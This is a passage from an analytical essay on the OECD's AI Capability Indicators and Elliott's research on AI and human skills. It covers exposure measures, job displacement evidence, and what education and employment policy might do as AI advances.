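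Elliott's argument depends on how many people could do the jobs that AI is furthest from being able to do, and this varies by job. Few people complete the training to become a psychiatrist, a judge or an anaesthesiologist, which is the pattern he feared. Firefighting and much community work are open to more people. The gap index can't distinguish between these cases because it measures only how far AI is from being able to do a job, and Elliott's test also requires knowing how far most people are.

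### How current the ratings are

The OECD planned to update the AI ratings at the beginning of 2026 and to include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The update had apparently not appeared by September. That month, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, described the indicators as "currently published in beta form". The exposure measure therefore probably uses the November 2024 ratings, although its summary refers only to "current" AI.

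The delay matters most for problem solving. The team concluded in a 2025 blog post that AI was "still well behind humans across all scales". By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI is now well ahead of nearly everyone in mathematics and much of programming. The level 1 rating for language models is plainly out of date, and the overall rating of 2 probably is too. The low ratings for manipulation and social interaction may be less outdated, since success in mathematics is little evidence that AI can handle objects in a cluttered kitchen.

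Even in 2025, though, it was misleading to describe AI as "behind humans" on the problem-solving scale, because the levels are ordered by what is difficult for AI, which is often quite different from what is difficult for people. In the OECD's example for the midpoint of the scale, AI identifies a new epidemic, coordinates dozens of robotic laboratories, proposes a treatment and helps to design a vaccine, while people direct the response, manage the crisis and deal with the ethical questions. An AI at that level can make medical discoveries that almost no human could make, but adapting a lesson to a class requires level 4. AI can therefore be low on such a scale and still outperform most adults on most of the problems they would meet at work.

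Out-of-date ratings could change the results considerably. According to Wealth Professional, if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, exposure would extend well beyond clerical work to computing and mathematical jobs, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. If AI has already advanced that far, the published scores make several of the obvious alternatives for displaced office workers look safer than they are. Lund and colleagues make a similar criticism of the 2023 scores. They think the scores' limitations have grown as people apply them to later years and other places.

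### The missing share of adults

PIAAC shows what percentage of adults reach each level of literacy. The OECD's accounts of how it built, rated and plans to use the nine scales give no such percentages. For many of the abilities, no formal test gives comparable results for people and AI, so the OECD would have no basis for these percentages. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

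A rating of 2 for social interaction could therefore mean that AI matches a tenth of adults or half of them. Elliott asked in 2018 whether computers' social skills are more like Level 1 or Level 3 literacy, and that question still has no answer. The ratings show that AI lacks parts of every ability, and level 5 implies that some people have those parts, but the ratings don't show whether most people have them or could learn them. Finding out would require testing representative samples of adults on skills such as negotiation and care, which would probably be a larger undertaking than PIAAC.

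### From exposure to job losses

The OECD presents its index as a measure of potential exposure and doesn't claim to predict job losses. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists costs, regulation, task structure, organisations' uptake and social choices among the other influences on jobs. Karamanli's report notes that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, draws on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries and finds no sign of widespread displacement. Few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, though the risk appeared larger for early-career and low-skilled workers. These results don't refute Elliott, who expected the full effects to take decades.

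Exposure scores are also only a rough guide to where people use AI. In a survey of American workers, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*) found that the scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. Within most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI, so people doing very similar work often differed in whether they used it.

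Where firms do adopt AI, lower costs can increase demand for the people who remain. Wealth Professional cites Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at the investment firm LPL Financial, who pointed to diagnostic imaging centres. The centres were hiring in 2026 because cheaper services had brought a surge in demand, although many observers had expected them to cut staff as AI took over more of the analysis. Demand for bookkeeping, however, had fallen.

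Workers who lose their jobs will differ in how easily they can find others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated 356 occupations on characteristics that help workers change jobs. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million worked in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, were in occupations with high exposure and low capacity to adapt. They were concentrated mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, which the OECD also places closest to current AI capabilities.

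## What education and employment policy should do

Exposure scores help identify workers at risk, but governments still have to decide how to help them. Elliott and his OECD team have discussed three responses: raising more people's skills above AI's level, teaching people to work with AI and combine a wider mix of skills, and changing the purpose of education. The team's 2023 report on literacy and numeracy recommended raising skills and preparing people to work with AI. Elliott and his colleagues wrote more about the purpose of education after the release of ChatGPT.

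### Raising skills above AI's level

The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the last chapter of the 2023 report, sets PIAAC's Levels 4 and 5 as the target for workers' skills, because the experts had judged AI to be better at literacy than a typical Level 3 adult. It suggests that countries learn from those with the most highly skilled workers. The median country had 10% of its workers at Levels 4 and 5 in literacy and 12% in numeracy, and would have to at least roughly double these shares to match the best countries. Even matching Finland, which had the highest literacy share at 25%, would leave three-quarters of workers below the target in literacy.

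The team also proposed, more narrowly, teaching people to evaluate texts and reflect on them, the kind of reading at which experts rated AI weakest. This would help people judge whether a source is credible, whatever AI can do. It probably wouldn't keep them ahead of AI for long, because the same experts expected AI to answer every question on the test by 2026. The team acknowledged that even very good readers might then be unable to compete, and that adults would probably use AI regularly for reading and calculation.

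But its main reason for raising foundation skills was that people need them to learn other things, such as analytic reasoning. A trainee nurse who doesn't understand percentages will struggle to learn about doses, even if software calculates them well.

This reason still applies if AI passes the whole test, but it supports a different policy. A policy meant to help adults outperform AI would focus on those just below Level 4, while the quarter of adults at Level 1 or below probably have the most to gain from one meant to make further learning possible. The 2023 report gives both reasons without separating the policies they support.

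People may also need a skill in order to check AI's work. Doucet (2026), in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, a report for the global federation of teachers' unions, Education International, describes a "novice's dilemma" in which the people who most need AI's help are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. Someone who can't read a contract won't notice that AI's summary has left out the penalty clause. This is a good argument for basic competence, but a Level 2 reader may catch a wrong date and still miss a misreading of a difficult argument. As AI improves, its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that few people can catch. Checking AI could then become a job for a small number of experts, which is the outcome Elliott warns about with his test.

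### Working with AI

The team also recommended preparing people to work with AI by giving them better digital skills and a more rounded set of skills overall. It argued that jobs are harder to automate when they combine many skills, and that workers with varied skills can change occupation more easily. Many countries are far from this goal. The Netherlands had the highest share of workers with at least Level 3 literacy and numeracy and at least Level 2 in problem solving with computers, at 42%. In nine countries the share was below 20%.

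Digital skills also vary widely between countries. About 80% of people in Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden use the internet in varied and complex ways, compared with about 40% in Greece and Poland. But the team pointed out that most adults in every country would probably have failed PIAAC's basic computer test in 1980. Most people learned to use computers within a few decades, while literacy hardly changed. This is the most hopeful evidence in the 2023 report because it shows that whole populations can learn some skills quickly.

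The team wrote that AI may help adults do reading and calculation "more effectively than they could do on their own". That doesn't show that skill in using AI will keep people employed, because an employer will compare a person using AI with AI working alone. Teaching people to use AI protects their jobs only where they still add something to the result.

Outside Elliott's project, the OECD and the European Commission produced *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. In Education International's *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), Susan Robertson and Michele Martini ask whether this framework and those of UNESCO, the UN's education agency, protect pupils or mainly promote more AI use, which gives technology companies more data. The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy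 in PISA in 2029. Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025), in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push to test*, object that this could make AI literacy a priority before anyone has shown the need for it or consulted enough of the people affected.

The framework's developers received feedback from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, but feedback on what a framework should contain doesn't show whether schools need it. The criticism applies to the advice to teach AI use, not to Elliott's comparisons of AI with human skills.

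### New questions after ChatGPT

In his essays and report of 2017 and 2018, Elliott asked how many people education could make more skilled than machines. In its 2025 texts, the team focused more on what education should cover. In its June 2025 report on the AI Capability Indicators, the OECD proposed using the ratings to discuss which learning goals schools should keep, revise, drop or add. It also suggested that if AI can reliably give lessons and feedback, teachers might spend more time mentoring and motivating students and dealing with difficult relationships in class.

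The team suggested that creativity and ethical judgement might become more important as other goals lose relevance. Elliott criticised this kind of forecast in 2018, and the team's report rated AI as highly in creativity as in any other ability.

In *Project goals, constraints and next steps* (2023), a single-author chapter written after ChatGPT appeared, Elliott asks which knowledge and skills schools should "continue, stop and start developing". He also asks how AI will change the number of people whose skills are below AI's in essentially everything they use at work. His questions had become broader, but nothing in the chapter suggests that he had given up his earlier concern.

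The chapter also sorts skills by how people acquire them. Schools teach basic capabilities, such as reading and elementary mathematics, to nearly everyone. Smaller groups learn professional capabilities, such as medicine or plumbing, usually when they are older. People pick up common capabilities, including speech, everyday reasoning, movement and social interaction, mostly without formal teaching.

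Elliott thought policy should depend on where AI advances fastest. If it advances fastest in common capabilities, more people will need the skills that schools teach. If it advances fastest in basic and professional capabilities, those skills may be needed less, and the length and approach of formal education may have to change substantially. He expected AI to displace large numbers of people from work only if it advanced quickly in all three kinds of capability.

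AI's progress since then looks closest to the case of basic and professional capabilities, because AI is strong in mathematics and programming and robots are still weak. The match isn't perfect, since AI has also become good at everyday conversation. If the pattern continues, there is less reason to upskill everyone. More of the remaining work would depend on abilities that most people already have, and Elliott argued in 2018 that moving people to simpler tasks is the easier adjustment. That adjustment might still be bad for pay and for people who spent years training for professions.

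Other parts of the project have hardly changed. Its OECD web page still lists the same two guiding questions, about AI's limits and the education people will need. The call for regular monitoring also predates ChatGPT. In the foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Schleicher described the project as the first steps towards a "PISA for AI". The 2023 report repeated the call, and the case for it has strengthened as AI progress has sped up.

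### Science lessons when AI outperforms scientists

In his 2023 chapter, Elliott planned to ask education researchers how learning goals might change if AI performed at a high level in a subject such as science. The OECD team and the National Academies did this at a workshop in Washington in September 2024. The OECD's *What should teachers teach and students learn* (2025) describes the workshop. Two of the seven invited specialists in science education had helped develop the Academies' 2012 framework for school science.

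The organisers asked them to assume that AI would outperform both average people and experts in all scientific reasoning and problem solving, soon enough to affect the job prospects of most current students. AI's physical and social abilities would still be limited, so full employment would remain possible, but people could no longer compete with AI in the scientific parts of their jobs.

Ten short stories illustrated such a world. In one, an AI assistant monitors the blood sugar of Jane, who has diabetes, and works out from her symptoms and diet that she is allergic to sesame. Joe, a nurse, treats wounds and leads an arthritis group, which takes practical skill and kindness. But the organisers noted that people in the story no longer need advanced knowledge of the science behind health care.

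The specialists concluded that schools should educate "competent outsiders", people who are not scientists but can understand and judge scientific information. They wanted students to learn how scientists establish knowledge, to take part in public decisions that involve science, to find meaning and enjoyment in science, and to understand what AI can and cannot do. Students would not all need to study the same material. They would concentrate on systems, such as ecosystems or the human body, and on reasoning about probability, rather than cover every discipline in full.

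One of the paper's examples compares two ways to teach a unit on sound. The conventional unit begins with waves, and students watch sugar jump on plastic wrap when someone hits a drum nearby. The alternative begins with noise in the students' neighbourhood. Students ask how the noise gets from the highway to their homes and which materials could reduce it. Both units teach physics, but the alternative also gives students a reason to care about the answer.

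These goals are close to the ones many school systems already have. The specialists thought AI would change the emphasis, moving science education away from preparing a minority for scientific careers. They had already supported such goals regardless of AI, so the workshop is weak evidence that powerful AI makes the goals necessary. But it does suggest that science would still be worth teaching if it no longer led to jobs.

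The specialists also resisted the assumption they were supposed to work from, that AI would beat experts at all scientific reasoning. Some doubted that AI could ever devise an innovative scientific theory, and the group criticised the scenario for ignoring inequality and political conflict. They replaced it with their own assumptions, including that AI would largely take over many tasks in science and engineering. This is a much weaker claim, and AI's later results in mathematics make the original one look less far-fetched. The harder task of designing lessons for students who will never reason better than a machine still needs to be done.

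### Writing and the calculator

In *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum*, Elliott's colleague Fuster Rabella (2025) applied the same kind of thinking to writing. Fuster Rabella takes the paper's scenarios for the future of schooling from Elliott's 2023 chapter and thanks him for encouragement and "intellectual provocations" that were key to its ideas. The proposals about writing are Fuster Rabella's own.

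The paper starts with pocket calculators, which many people in the 1970s feared would ruin children's arithmetic. About a fifth of American middle-school students had access to one in mathematics lessons in 1986, and 81% did by 1992. Teachers could spend less time on long calculations and more on problem solving. National test results from 2000 showed no significant link between calculator use and scores among fourth-graders, but eighth-graders who used calculators more often in class tended to score higher. This correlation doesn't show that calculators raised scores, and the older students had already learned arithmetic.

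Fuster Rabella argues that AI could do something similar for writing. Spelling and handwriting take up much of a young writer's attention, and studies have found that children produce longer and better texts when they dictate. If AI handled the mechanics, classes could spend more time on planning, argument and the needs of readers.

But AI can also do much of the composing, as Fuster Rabella recognises. In the paper's example, children aged about nine to twelve write stories about robots. Without AI, they draw their robots, write the stories, comment on each other's work and revise it. With AI, they plan the story and choose which comments to use, while AI writes the first draft and helps revise it. A calculator leaves the child to work out how to solve the problem, whereas AI in this lesson does a large part of what the child is there to learn.

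The paper answers three objections:

- **Prompting could take up the time saved.** Fuster Rabella replies that giving AI good instructions uses the same skills as planning a text, and that better models will need less careful instructions. This is convincing, but it also means that lessons in using AI may soon be out of date.
- **Students may think and learn less.** The paper points out that people can learn well by testing themselves or explaining ideas aloud, and that some common kinds of writing, such as copying notes word for word, teach little. It accepts that putting an idea into a sentence often clarifies it.
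- **Reading may suffer.** Practice in handwriting and spelling helps young children learn to read. Fuster Rabella replies that schools have long taught reading and writing separately. That shows children can learn to read without relying on writing lessons, but not that they would learn equally well.

The evidence on learning is a reason to be cautious about the robot lesson. In its *Digital Education Outlook*, the OECD (2026) found that generative AI has benefits for teachers and tutors but can undermine students' learning unless it is designed to help them acquire skills. A student who uses it can hand in a better essay but learn less from writing it. Fuster Rabella's other suggestions, in which AI quizzes students or asks follow-up questions as they explain an idea, seem safer because the students still do the thinking.

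Fuster Rabella also asks whether reading and writing will remain essential for everyone. In 2018, 49% of 15-year-olds across the OECD said they read only if they had to, and research suggests that people understand recordings about as well as text when they can pause and replay them. The idea that some people may not need to read and write is more radical than the position of the 2023 team report, which treated literacy as the basis for other learning. Fuster Rabella presents the idea as speculation and doesn't recommend rapid reform.

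### Aims besides work

Measuring education by whether people can outperform machines leaves out much of what schools do. Fuster Rabella uses the philosopher Gert Biesta's account of three functions of education: giving people knowledge and skills, introducing them to a society's values and traditions, and helping them think and act independently. AI could make some skills less valuable to employers without making the other functions less important.

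The project's contributors largely accept this in their later texts. In his 2023 chapter, Elliott planned work on goals beyond the labour market that would draw on history and the perspectives of cultural minorities. In 2025 the OECD team wrote that its indicators can't settle questions of value. Fuster Rabella goes furthest, imagining schools that prepare people for work but not necessarily for employment.

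Doucet argues that AI disrupts the conditions in which schools can achieve the purpose of education, but doesn't change that purpose. The workshop's results are closer to this view than to the idea of a completely new purpose, since the specialists mostly gave more weight to goals that schools already had. But they warned that even this could lead people to see science as a lower priority if schools taught it more like one of the liberal arts, and that science would then have to compete with subjects traditionally seen as less useful for growth and jobs.

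### Employment policy beyond education

More meaningful lessons would not replace the income of a bookkeeper who has lost their job. The 2023 report relies mainly on the standard economic view that AI will lower costs, increase demand and create new tasks. It notes that AI-related job openings in the United States rose from about 20,000 in 2012 to almost 150,000 in 2018. That is a large increase, but the number of openings is still tiny compared with a workforce of over 150 million, and the figures don't show that displaced clerks could do those jobs.

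In his 2023 chapter, Elliott planned a more practical approach. AI experts and job analysts would study between 25 and 100 tasks from across the economy, decide which parts AI could do, and redesign each task so that people could do it with AI's support. They would consider current AI and several levels of capability it might reach in the next five to twenty years. In 2025 the OECD team added discussions with people from the relevant occupations, starting with whether society ever wants AI to do the task. The team also suggested mapping which regions are more exposed to AI, to guide "appropriate policy responses", but didn't say what those responses should be.

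None of these texts from 2023 and 2025 proposes income support for displaced workers, changes to taxation, or rules on when firms may adopt AI. The 2023 report mentions regulation only as one factor in how AI spreads. The gap is understandable in a project run by the OECD's centre for research on education, but it matters for Elliott's argument because if most people can't learn the remaining jobs in time, better schooling won't replace their wages. Governments will then face the question he raised in 2014 about the role of paid work in distributing income.

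A policy on adoption could start by asking whether society wants AI to do a task, but the team doesn't say who would decide or what would happen if an employer disagreed. Brown and Keep cite a German proposal on collective bargaining that is more specific about who should have a say.
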